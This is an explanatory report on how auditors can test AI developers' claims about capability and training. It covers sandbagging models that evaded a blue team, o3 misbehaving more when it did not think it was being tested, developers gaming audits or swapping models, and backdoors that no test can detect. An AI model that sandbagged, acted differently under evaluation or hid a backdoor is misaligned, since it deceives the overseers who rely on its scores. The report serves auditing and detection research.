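The blue team correctly classified one of five models in phase one and two of five in phase two, while random guessing would average 2.5. In each phase it identified one of the two sandbagging models. It also wrongly flagged all three benign models in phase one and two of them in phase two. After phase one, the team said it was confident that only Cedar should be deployed, but Cedar was the sandbagging model it had missed.

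Black-box methods did worst. The blue team used AI agents to read transcripts, and one agent found Baobab's score of 49.9% suspicious because it was so close to half. Changing the prompt raised the scores of benign models as much as those of sandbaggers, even when the prompt was unrelated to the task. Yew's and Cedar's results fit Mahran's proof well. Yew was the same small model that the blue team had been given as a trusted comparison, but the team was 95% confident that it was hiding something because it was weaker than they expected. Cedar, which imitated that model, passed.

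The white-box method used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate honest from dishonest statements. Its readings were clearly higher on Cedar across many tests. But double negatives also triggered it, it gave no useful signal on Oak, and the blue team did not trust it enough to act on it.

Training was the blue team's most effective method. The team trained every model except Yew on a single correct answer to a test question, and Cedar's scores jumped. It ran out of time to train Yew, or to train any model on the hacking exercises. It trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement in hacking and became less suspicious, which changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one hacking example, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. The secret trigger had raised it by only 13, so the training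 had probably taught Oak something new as well as revealing hidden ability. Training also improved benign models, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions and remained under suspicion.

Taylor and colleagues concluded that the blue team could not reliably distinguish sandbagging models from benign ones, and that removing sandbagging by training may be easier than detecting it. With one blue team and ten models, including those in a trial game, they could not estimate general error rates. In the trial, where the sandbaggers were cruder, the team identified one, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The red team also trained the concealment directly into its models, as a developer trying to fool evaluators might. A model that had to reason its way to sandbagging might be easier to catch, or might resist training better than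 Cedar and Oak did.

### Unwilling model or weak test

When a model scores below its real ability, either the model is deliberately underperforming or the tester did not try hard enough. A developer can test too weakly out of haste, to save money, or because a low score suits it, and a small token budget is enough to lower the score even if the model is honest. (A developer could also alter the model's answers for the test, which calls for different defences.) Further training raises the score in both cases, as the auditing game showed, so the auditor cannot tell from that alone which one applies.

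One way to find out why a model scored low is to hold the model fixed and vary the test. If the score climbs steadily with the token budget, the original test allowed too few tokens. AISI found that on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model's score leveled off within the usual budget. A plateau rules out a shortage of tokens as the explanation, but a sandbagging model could also produce one. If an outside team gets a much better score from the same model with better tools, the developer's test didn't bring out the model's full ability. Outsiders can only make that comparison if their access is similar to the developer's, and Apollo Research argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that external testers should by default have whatever access the developer's own testers used.

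Alternatively, the auditor can keep the test the same and vary what the model believes about its situation. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting AI deception, did this by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. They measured misbehaviour rather than capability, but an auditor could look for the same pattern in capability scores. If a score changed with the model's belief about being tested, a poor scaffold would not explain the change.

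Multiple-choice questions offer another test. A model that knows nothing should score about 25% on questions with four options. On 100 such questions, a guesser would get 10 or fewer right only about once in 7,000 tries, so a model that scores that badly almost certainly knows the answers it is avoiding. Psychologists use the same logic to detect patients who fake memory loss. The method looked less promising for AI in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), where small models told to underperform favoured particular answer positions and did not avoid the right answers. A capable model that underperforms on purpose could also escape detection by aiming for 25%.

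Asking the model directly is even worse. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, which nobody had trained to sandbag, falsely admitted to sandbagging on 3 of 11 yes-or-no questions, and a smaller Llama model did so on 6. Reading a model's reasoning is more useful while models still reason openly. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. That method would not have worked on Cedar or Oak, which did not need to reason about sandbagging.

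An adversarial auditor often does not need to know why a model scored low on an earlier test, because one higher score refutes the claim that it lacks the capability. The cause matters for what happens next. Better tests will fix the problem if the developer under-elicited the model, but if the model was sandbagging, every other low score it has produced is open to doubt.

### What an honest upper bound would contain

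Redwood Research suggests having a test team stand in for the people the developer is worried about. If 100 full-time contractors cannot get a model to help with an attack, a lone terrorist with less skill and time probably can't either. The team's result is an upper bound on what a particular group could achieve with today's tools, so the developer has to test again as tools improve. The bound also relies on a separate argument that the model was not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Even then, the developer cannot honestly claim that nobody will ever get the model to help.

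For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real-world ability, because AI agents rarely do as well in practice as on benchmarks. This reasoning is sensible if the model performs as well as it can on the benchmarks, so METR listed the assumptions it accepted on OpenAI's word, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.

A report that lets an outsider judge such a claim would contain:

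- **The model and the threshold.** It would identify the versions tested, including any without refusals, and the score that would have counted as dangerous, fixed before the tests began.
- **Scores across a range of budgets.** *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability as a function of computing power. Readers need to know whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.
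- **The elicitation effort.** This includes the prompts, tools and training that the team tried, the hours it spent and the methods that failed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim without these details as a claim about a testing configuration.
- **Cheating and refusals.** The report would give the number of each and the result under every reasonable way of scoring them.
- **Evidence against sandbagging.** It would state how often the same detection methods caught planted sandbaggers and how often they accused honest models.
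- **Assumptions.** *Declare and Justify* (2024) holds that several assumptions must be true before tests can justify confidence that a dangerous capability is absent. One is that warning signs appear early enough for evaluators to act on them. The report would separate what the testers checked from what the developer told them.
- **A safety margin and an expiry date.** The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers of the riskiest models to allow a margin for uncertainty.

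*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes a simpler rule, that developers publish the result as a lower bound and disclose the elicitation conditions. That would be more accurate than most denials, but readers would have to guess how far the model's capability exceeds the reported result. The fuller report at least gives reasons to think the difference is small.

Outside evidence can sometimes support a developer's claim that a model lacks a capability when the developer's own evidence does not. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's case was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence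 alone. It agreed because its own tests pointed the same way and because, since the model's release, nobody had publicly reported it automating research in any key field. An auditor has no such public record for a model that has never left the company. Customers have not spent months trying to get more out of it, so the auditor has to rely more on its own elicitation.

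## Stopping the developer from shaping the test

Even careful elicitation measures only the system that answers the auditor's questions, and the developer chooses that system. In a black-box audit, a developer that can recognize the auditor's questions can answer them differently without changing its product. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) calls this audit manipulation.

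Developers can often easily tell when they are being audited. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that regulators currently have to notify a company before auditing it. Even without notice, a developer may recognise an auditor by a registered account, the use of a published benchmark or hundreds of similar questions in an hour.

### Meta and the Japanese regulators

According to a Reuters investigation based on internal Meta documents, Japanese officials were upset by scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared they would make it verify the identity of every advertiser (Carrier Management, 2025; Malay Mail, *‘Not findable’*, 2026). Meta noticed that the regulators were searching its Ad Library, a public database of adverts, as a "simple test" of how well it dealt with scams.

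Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam adverts in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. According to their documents, the aim was to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 of these adverts in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent adverts were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta then added the tactic to a playbook for other markets, including the United States and Europe.

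Meta replied that this was not misleading, because staff removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a reasonable defence against a charge of lying, since the search results were accurate and some scams did disappear. But the regulators were using a few searches to judge the whole platform. Once Meta had cleaned up the results for those searches, those results no longer indicated how many scams a different search would find. Fixing only what the regulators could see was far cheaper than verifying all advertisers, which would have cost Meta an estimated $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue.

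### When the tested model is not the one in use

An AI developer can go further and give the auditor a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies a commercial version of this called model substitution, in which a company sells access to a named model but secretly runs a cheaper one. To avoid detection, the company can send questions that match known test questions to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one. A developer hiding a dangerous ability could reverse this routing and give the auditor a weaker model than the one its own staff use.

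Text alone is weak evidence of which model wrote it. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their compressed versions, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name didn't work either, because a hidden instruction to claim another identity usually overrode the true answer. The probabilities that some services report for each word are better evidence, but the company can stop reporting them.

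*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a more sensitive test for an auditor who has a copy of the model the company claims to be running. The auditor collects answers from the service and uses the copy to calculate how surprising each would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest companies also change how a model writes, for instance by adjusting its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Such changes shift all the answers together, so the method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then flags the service if too many answers are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

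With 200 questions, the method flagged 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, it caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. The simulated cheating services swapped models at random, so the experiments did not cover a company that recognises the auditor and always sends it the genuine model.

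For a closed model, the auditor has no copy to compare with. Brundage and colleagues think it may be possible to detect large changes to a model's weights by querying it from outside, but they say researchers need to better understand the limits of these techniques. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked whether companies' published records could be used instead. Of the nine AI companies they examined, seven published numerical safety results and all nine gave their models version labels, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it was serving was the one it had evaluated. A label can also stay the same when the model changes. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through several upgrades, which it recorded in its changelog. Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a chip, or cryptographic proofs could show which model produced an answer, but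 the developer has to agree to use them.

A model can also distort a test without its developer's help, by behaving differently when it recognises an evaluation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tries to reduce this in automated audits, where one AI model invents a scenario and simulates the tools that the tested model uses. Giving the auditing model more computing power and matching its software to a real deployment substantially narrowed the gap in realism but did not close it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends limiting the safety claim to test conditions if the model's behaviour reverses outside the test, and weakening the claim by a stated amount if the behaviour only gets worse.

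### How few answers a developer has to change

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how much a developer would have to falsify. Their example is a fairness audit of a classifier, a model that gives yes-or-no answers, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor measures the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates of positive answers:

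d = P(yes | group 1) − P(yes | group 0)

If the model approves 60% of men and 52% of women, the gap is 0.08. The developer passes if the absolute gap on the auditor's n questions is at most a tolerance, ε.

Suppose the true gap is too large. Changing one answer about a member of a group of 200 moves that group's approval rate by 1/200, and changing one in a smaller group moves the rate further. The cheapest way to cheat is therefore to change answers about the smaller group. If s is the number of questions about that group, the developer has to change at least

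m = (|d| − ε) × s

answers, rounded up. In an audit of 400 questions, split evenly between the groups, s is 200. A developer whose gap is 0.01 above the tolerance has to change 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers. If only 40 of the 400 questions concerned the smaller group, one change would be enough.

To catch this, the auditor can include some questions to which it already knows the system's true answer, for example because it asked them earlier through the public service. Godinot and colleagues call these canaries. If the developer falsifies even one of them, the auditor knows that it cheated. With k canaries, the probability of catching the developer is

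1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the probability that the developer fails to recognise a canary. Even if it never recognises one (q = 1), 20 canaries among 400 questions have only about a 10% chance of exposing two false answers. They have an 88% chance of exposing 40, but a developer would need that many only to hide a gap 0.2 above the tolerance. Small violations are thus both the cheapest to hide and the hardest to catch. To have a 95% chance of exposing two false answers, the auditor would need to know the true answers to 311 of the 400 questions beforehand, which would leave little reason to ask them.

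The canaries also have to stay secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that if a company knows which answers the auditor would find plausible, and at least one set of those answers is fair, it can always appear both fair and honest by sending that set. Companies can do this when auditors check answers against a public dataset, so the researchers recommend a private one.

### Hiding the real questions in a larger set

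Godinot and colleagues propose an oblivious audit, in which the developer never learns which questions the auditor checks. The auditor and the developer agree on a large set of candidate questions, and the developer answers all of them. The developer then sends the auditor a digest, a short code computed from the answers, which commits the developer to those answers without revealing them. The auditor picks questions at random and fetches only their answers, using a cryptographic method called private information retrieval. The auditor encrypts each request, and the developer's computer processes it against the whole database, so the developer can't tell which entry the auditor wanted. The auditor sees no more answers than it would in an ordinary audit. Fetching an answer from a one-gigabyte database took about 0.12 seconds.

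The developer now has to cheat across the whole candidate set. It also has to allow for bad luck, because the random sample may look less fair than the set as a whole. According to the paper's main theorem, to pass with probability at least 1 − δ it is enough to change

(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / s)) × S

answers, where d is now the gap across the candidate set and S is the number of candidate questions about the smaller group. The square root is the safety margin. Suppose the auditor hides its 400 questions among 2,000, again evenly split, and the developer wants a 95% chance of hiding the same excess of 0.01. The margin is about 0.21, so the developer changes 220 answers, or 11% of them, and 20 canaries would catch it about 90% of the time.

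However, the theorem proves only that this number of changes is sufficient, not that it is necessary. A developer that accepted roughly an even chance of passing could skip the margin and change only 10 of the 2,000 answers. That is the same proportion as 2 in 400, so the canaries would catch it no more often than before. Enlarging the candidate set would not help, because the number of false answers would grow in proportion. The protection comes from the developer's uncertainty. Two false answers guarantee a pass in the open audit, but in the hidden one a developer has to either gamble on the sample or falsify enough answers to risk exposure.

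The researchers calculated the effect on three real datasets, for a developer trying to hide half of its gap. The hidden audit requires the same number of answers as the open one but draws them from a candidate set twice as large. The table shows three of the seven cases, with 50 canaries that the developer fails to recognise 80% of the time.

| Prediction (groups compared) | Answers changed, open audit | Answers changed, hidden audit | Chance of being caught, open | Chance of being caught, hidden |
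|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal reoffending (race) | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit-card default (gender) | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech (language) | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 2% | 3% |

Hiding the questions roughly doubled the chance of catching the developer in most cases, but the doubling depends on how the researchers modelled the cheating. In all seven cases the safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so no amount of cheating could meet the theorem's condition. The researchers assumed that the developer would then erase the gap entirely. That takes twice the proportion of false answers that erasing half the gap does, which accounts for the doubling. A less cautious developer would change fewer answers and run a smaller risk of being caught.

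In the hate speech test, the developer needed few false answers whether or not the questions were hidden, because the gap was under 0.01 and the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates. Godinot and colleagues suggest sampling more questions about small groups. The candidate set also has to resemble the system's real use, or the developer could pass the audit and still treat its users unfairly.

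### Trading access for queries and computing power

An auditor who cannot get the developer to open up its model might ask for something else, such as more queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested when such substitutes work. They trained small neural networks, which they used as probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how much of the target model the probe could see, how many queries it got, and how large it was, with size standing for computing power.

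| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Queries and computing power |
| Detect an answer that belongs to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internals |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer |

In the fairness task, extra access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, and black-box access already provides those answers.

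The second task simulated audit manipulation. For half of the questions, the dishonest developer returned the model's response to a similar question that had the opposite answer. The researchers scored the probes by how often they would rank a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model. An auditor who suspects this manipulation therefore can't substitute extra queries for access. But the simulated developer always handed over genuine internal activity, though for the wrong question. A developer that also fabricated the activity might be harder to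 catch.

In the lie-detection task, more transcripts could partly make up for less access to the model's internals. Probes that read only the text of the replies and their word probabilities scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts. Probes that also saw the internal layer nearest the output scored 0.92 after only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 after 3,000. Deeper layers added almost nothing, except in Mistral's model, where they kept helping and enough transcripts could make up for having no internal access. A rule based on tests of one model may therefore require too much or too little access to another.

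The lie detectors also did worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. The researchers trained them on models that had been told to deceive, then tested them on lies that arose in other ways, such as a model denying knowledge to a user who had said they wanted to cause harm. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one type of lie it fell to about 0.5 for two of the models. More training data often made this worse, probably because the probes fitted the familiar lies too closely. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of deception to expect, so 0.67 is a better guide to real audits than 0.99.

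### Developers that plan around the audit

A developer can also do well in an audit without giving false answers, by fixing the problems the auditor is most likely to notice. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this as a game. The auditor first announces how it will divide its attention among several kinds of harm. The developer sees this plan and then decides how to divide its own effort to reduce them.

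The auditor's attention consists of the staff time available to follow up on suspicious results and the accuracy of the audit's statistics. Accuracy is limited because the audit adds random noise to the statistics it publishes, to protect the people in the data. This technique, differential privacy, sets a fixed privacy budget, so making one statistic more accurate means making another less accurate. The developer wants to minimise the harm that the audit is likely to expose plus its own costs, so it puts more effort into reducing a harm that the auditor watches closely than into reducing an equally serious one that the auditor can barely see.

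One worked example has three harms of equal size. If the auditor splits its attention evenly, the developer reduces each harm to about 84% of its original level. If the auditor puts 60% of its follow-up and 80% of its privacy budget into the first harm, that harm falls to 69%, but the other two fall only to 95%. The shift is worthwhile because the auditor considers the first harm three times as important. The second plan is about 17% better by the paper's main measure, which counts leftover harm more heavily where the audit detects it poorly.

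Uneven attention can also backfire. Burnat and Davidson prove that the outcome is strictly worse than if the developer had ignored the plan and split its effort equally, provided that the two harms are of equal size, the developer spends its whole budget, and the less visible harm counts for at least as much in the measure. Each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before, so moving effort to the watched harm prevents less damage than it allows in the neglected one. Outside these conditions, the developer's response can make things better or worse.

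They also wrote an algorithm that accounts for the developer's reaction when choosing the auditor's plan. In simulations with moderate or large privacy budgets, it improved on an even split by 5% to 14% when all harms mattered equally, and by 20% to 44% when some mattered more than others. Nobody has yet tested whether real developers respond to announced plans this way, though Meta's focus on popular search terms suggests that some would. The model also assumes that the auditor publishes its plan, so it does not show how much the auditor would gain by keeping the plan secret.

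### From small classifiers to frontier models

The arithmetic of altered answers applies to systems of any size that give yes-or-no decisions, including a frontier model that screens job applicants. The argument about public test sets also applies, because it depends only on what the developer knows about the test.

Canaries are a much less certain test of capability claims. If a loan classifier gives the auditor a different answer from the one it gave a customer, something has changed. But a frontier model that fails a hacking task may really be unable to do it. A useful canary would be a task that outsiders have already seen the same model complete, and even then the model might fail a second attempt because its answers vary. If only staff use the model, there may be no such tasks, and with no canaries (k = 0) the chance of catching a cheat is zero, however many answers the developer falsifies.

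Hiding the questions among decoys can also take far more compute. A classifier can answer 2,000 yes-or-no questions instead of 400 with almost no extra compute, but some of AISI's hacking tasks need 10 million tokens per attempt, and hiding each one among four decoys would multiply the compute by five. The auditor also has to fix the list of questions in advance, whereas elicitation relies on rewording a request after seeing how the model responded. Godinot and colleagues expect their method to extend to other measures of fairness, but they have not tried it on open-ended tasks.

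Of these experiments, only the lie detection and substitution tests used large language models, all open-weight models that the researchers could run themselves. The trade-offs have not been tested on the largest closed models.

All of these methods also assume that the developer acknowledges a system and lets someone query it. An oblivious audit needs a developer that will answer the candidate questions, and a substitution test needs a named model to compare with. Even when a developer acknowledges a system, outsiders may not be able to query it. Goyal and colleagues note that the outside investigators whom OpenAI let examine the Hugging Face break-in could not query the main model involved. They had to rely on evidence that OpenAI held.

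## Checking claims about how a model was trained

Querying a model shows an auditor what it does now but reveals much less about how the developer trained it. Developers make claims about training too. A company may say that it left certain data out, kept a training run below a computing limit, or never taught the model to favour anyone's interests. Training leaves much stronger evidence for checking some of these claims than others.

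| Training claim | Trace in the finished model | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | Slightly better predictions on text from the training set, an effect that fades as training continues | The dataset in the order of use, with saved snapshots of the weights |
| Amount of computing | The number of weights, but not how long training lasted | Snapshots that an auditor can re-run, and logs from the chips |
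| Objectives rewarded | Habits that would have scored well in training | The scoring program and samples of the answers it scored |
| Behaviour trained in | The behaviour itself, if the auditor finds an input that brings it out | The data from the later stages of training |

The amount of computing used in training leaves the least evidence in the finished model. Two models of the same size may have had very different amounts of training, and neither contains a record of the failed runs that came before it.

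### A model with a planted objective

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested whether auditors could work out what a model's training had rewarded. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the design. A red team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to aim for answers that reward models would score highly, whether or not they helped the user. The red team then trained it not to reveal this aim.

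Four blue teams had to find the model's unknown objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, using behavioural tests, tools for reading the model's internal activity, and searches of the data. The fourth team had neither weights nor data, and it failed.

Google DeepMind attributes the success largely to having samples of the training data. The game alone cannot establish this, because the losing team lacked the model's weights as well as the samples. The game also tested only one model with one planted objective.

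A larger experiment suggests that access to a model's weights without its training data helps auditors less than one might expect. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The auditor, an AI agent with no access to the training data, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

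The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity raised the rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. One of these tools, meant to make the model more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3%. The best tool reached 58% without access to the target's weights, by having a second model write varied scraps of text for the target to continue. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a modest budget, so a stronger auditor might get more out of the internal tools.

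The training method mattered as much as the tools. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, others from chats demonstrating it. The best tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on the document-trained models. It helped much less on the chat-trained models, and hardly at all once the researchers had trained those models harder against confessing. An auditor who finds nothing therefore cannot easily estimate how likely the search was to succeed, because that depends on a training method the developer may be withholding.

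### Topics a model avoids

Outsiders can map a model's refusals better than most other trained-in behaviour. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, wrote a program that searches for refused topics the way a web crawler follows links. It writes the first words of the model's answer (or of its private reasoning) and lets the model continue, a technique called prefilling.

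The crawler starts with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and makes the model begin its reply as if recalling a list of forbidden subjects. It keeps the first ten items and discards duplicates. For each new item, it has the model write six requests about the subject and then answer them. If the model refuses at least half the time, the item counts as refused and becomes the starting point for another round. Another model then groups the results into topics.

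The researchers first tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose safety training data is public and covers 36 topics. Within 1,000 prompts, the crawler recovered 30 of them by the per-category counts (31 according to the paper's summary). Asking the model what it would not discuss recovered 28 with fewer prompts, so the crawler offered little advantage on this model.

The method was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, whose training data is not public. It found subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that asking the model directly had missed. In 96% of the refusals in a sample of 300 responses, the model closed its reasoning immediately before refusing, but 40% of the responses with this pattern were not refusals. When the researchers forced the pattern on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three. The pattern can suggest censorship training, but it is not a reliable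 test for it.

Perplexity had retrained a version of the DeepSeek model to remove this censorship, and found none when it tested the model on a fixed set of questions. The crawler still got the same kind of refusals from a compressed copy of the retrained model. An auditor who checked only the questions in the developer's own benchmark would have missed them.

An auditor can't tell from a refusal alone who caused it or whether it was intended. Comparing the model with its parent model can help. DeepSeek-R1-70B is a retrained Llama-3.3-70B, so if only DeepSeek-R1-70B avoids a subject, the retraining probably caused it. For a withheld system, an auditor has no parent model to compare with, and the developer may not allow prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply.

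### Backdoors that no test can find

Anyone can trigger a model's refusal by asking the right question, but a backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input carries a secret signal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under some standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will find.

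Their trainer produces a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1, along with a secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ such that

h(x′) = −h(x)

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that pays a company to train a model that approves loans. The company then sells applicants a way to guarantee approval by slightly changing the amount they request. This backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honest one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

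A trainer can use a digital signature to hide a backdoor from black-box testing. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The trainer adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and the rest as a signature, and that takes over the answer if the signature is valid. Because a tester cannot forge a signature, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the tampered and original models differ. This works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. An auditor who can read the weights might notice the signature checker, which is not hidden, but still could not trigger it.

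**What it rules out for white-box inspection.** This result is stronger and covers far fewer models. The main one is a network with a single hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The trainer is supposed to draw the numbers gᵢ at random and train only the weights wᵢ, but a dishonest trainer can draw the gᵢ from a distribution that looks the same and conceals a secret direction, called the key. Adding the key to the input x moves every cosine by about half a turn, which flips its sign and so reverses the answer. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An auditor may therefore have the weights, the training data and the supposedly random numbers and still be unable to tell that anything is wrong. A similar construction works for another simple network, on the assumption that sparse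 PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates, is hard.

Retraining a model does not reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rewrite any network, at roughly the same size, so that ordinary further training does not change it, though an auditor would presumably find the lack of change suspicious. The researchers left open whether their white-box backdoors can survive retraining.

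The trainer uses the white-box backdoor by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who obtains one input both with and without the key can subtract one from the other to recover the key and use the backdoor too. A victim's records could therefore reveal the backdoor even though inspecting the weights could not.

### What the theorem leaves open

In the white-box backdoor constructions, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so an auditor who can check the training would have to check those too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply the numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them fairly, or that several parties generate them jointly, which works if at least one party is honest. Proving that a training run was correct takes much more computation than the run itself. Such a proof also helps only when both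 sides have agreed on a training procedure, and frontier developers design their own and keep them secret.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the backdoor in the cosine network gave the trainer little advantage, because an outsider without the key can efficiently find input changes at least as powerful as the trainer's. They then built a backdoor for a class of deep networks that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect, apart from a small margin of error. It lets the trainer make the model treat very different inputs as nearly identical, but it requires a random, frozen first layer, which large language models do not normally have. Another team has extended the theory to language models using a technique for scrambling programs, which Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

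Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found that when a trainer installs a secret rule only through labelled training examples, a rule too hard for an auditor to learn is also too hard to install. An auditor with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn any rule it teaches the model. In tests on four language models, the trainer and the auditor succeeded or failed together.

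That is reassuring about outsiders who slip poisoned text into a dataset, but less so about a dishonest developer, who also controls the weights and the random numbers. An auditor may also have no examples of the trigger to learn from.

AI systems have recently found weaknesses in several cryptographic schemes, which raises the question of whether the theorem's assumptions still hold. The black-box result does not depend on any one scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack that significantly weakens the signature scheme HAWK, but a trainer could use a different signature scheme.

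The white-box result needs more care because Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography bear on its theorem more directly than the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their joint statement. Those weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which rely mostly on lattices, and the statement, published by Anthropic, calls them unrelated to the lattice papers. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reported, apparently of the work in those papers, that Anthropic's models had found a theoretical method for attacking problems used in encryption, with no practical attack yet. A faster attack would refute the theorem's assumption only if it were efficient in the sense above. A less efficient one would still make backdoors of a given size easier to find.

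The sparse PCA version assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that no efficient algorithm is known for the hard cases despite decades of effort. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) bases new encryption on the same assumption.

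### Proof of training data

Because the finished model may not reveal how it was trained, the auditor may need the training records and a way to check whether they are genuine. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls a protocol for this a "proof of training data". The developer gives the auditor a transcript containing the data in order, the code and settings, and snapshots of the weights saved during training. The auditor then tests whether that data could have produced those snapshots.

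The most direct test is to re-run a stretch of training from one snapshot and see whether it arrives at the next. Hardware noise means that it never arrives exactly, so the auditor measures the miss relative to how far the weights moved:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the developer's snapshots and Ŵᵢ is the auditor's result. Re-running everything would take as much compute as the original training, so the auditor re-runs a random sample of stretches. Suppose a transcript has 100 stretches and the auditor re-runs five. The auditor has a 68% chance of picking at least one falsified stretch if the developer falsified 20, and a 5% chance if the developer falsified one.

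Another test takes less compute and covers every stretch of training. Models briefly overfit to what they have just seen, so their predictions on a piece of text improve most in the snapshot immediately after training on it. The auditor compares that improvement with the improvement on text the model never saw, and finds the threshold that a tenth of the unseen texts fall below. About a tenth of any skipped texts should fall below it too. If 4% of the supposed training texts fall below the threshold, the developer can have skipped at most about 40% of them (0.04/0.10).

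The developer also has to commit to its starting weights and data order through a random seed. Otherwise it could start "training" from a model it had already finished, or order the data to steer training towards such a model. Using a seed that the developer did not choose, with a public random-number generator, should also block the method that the white-box backdoors rely on.

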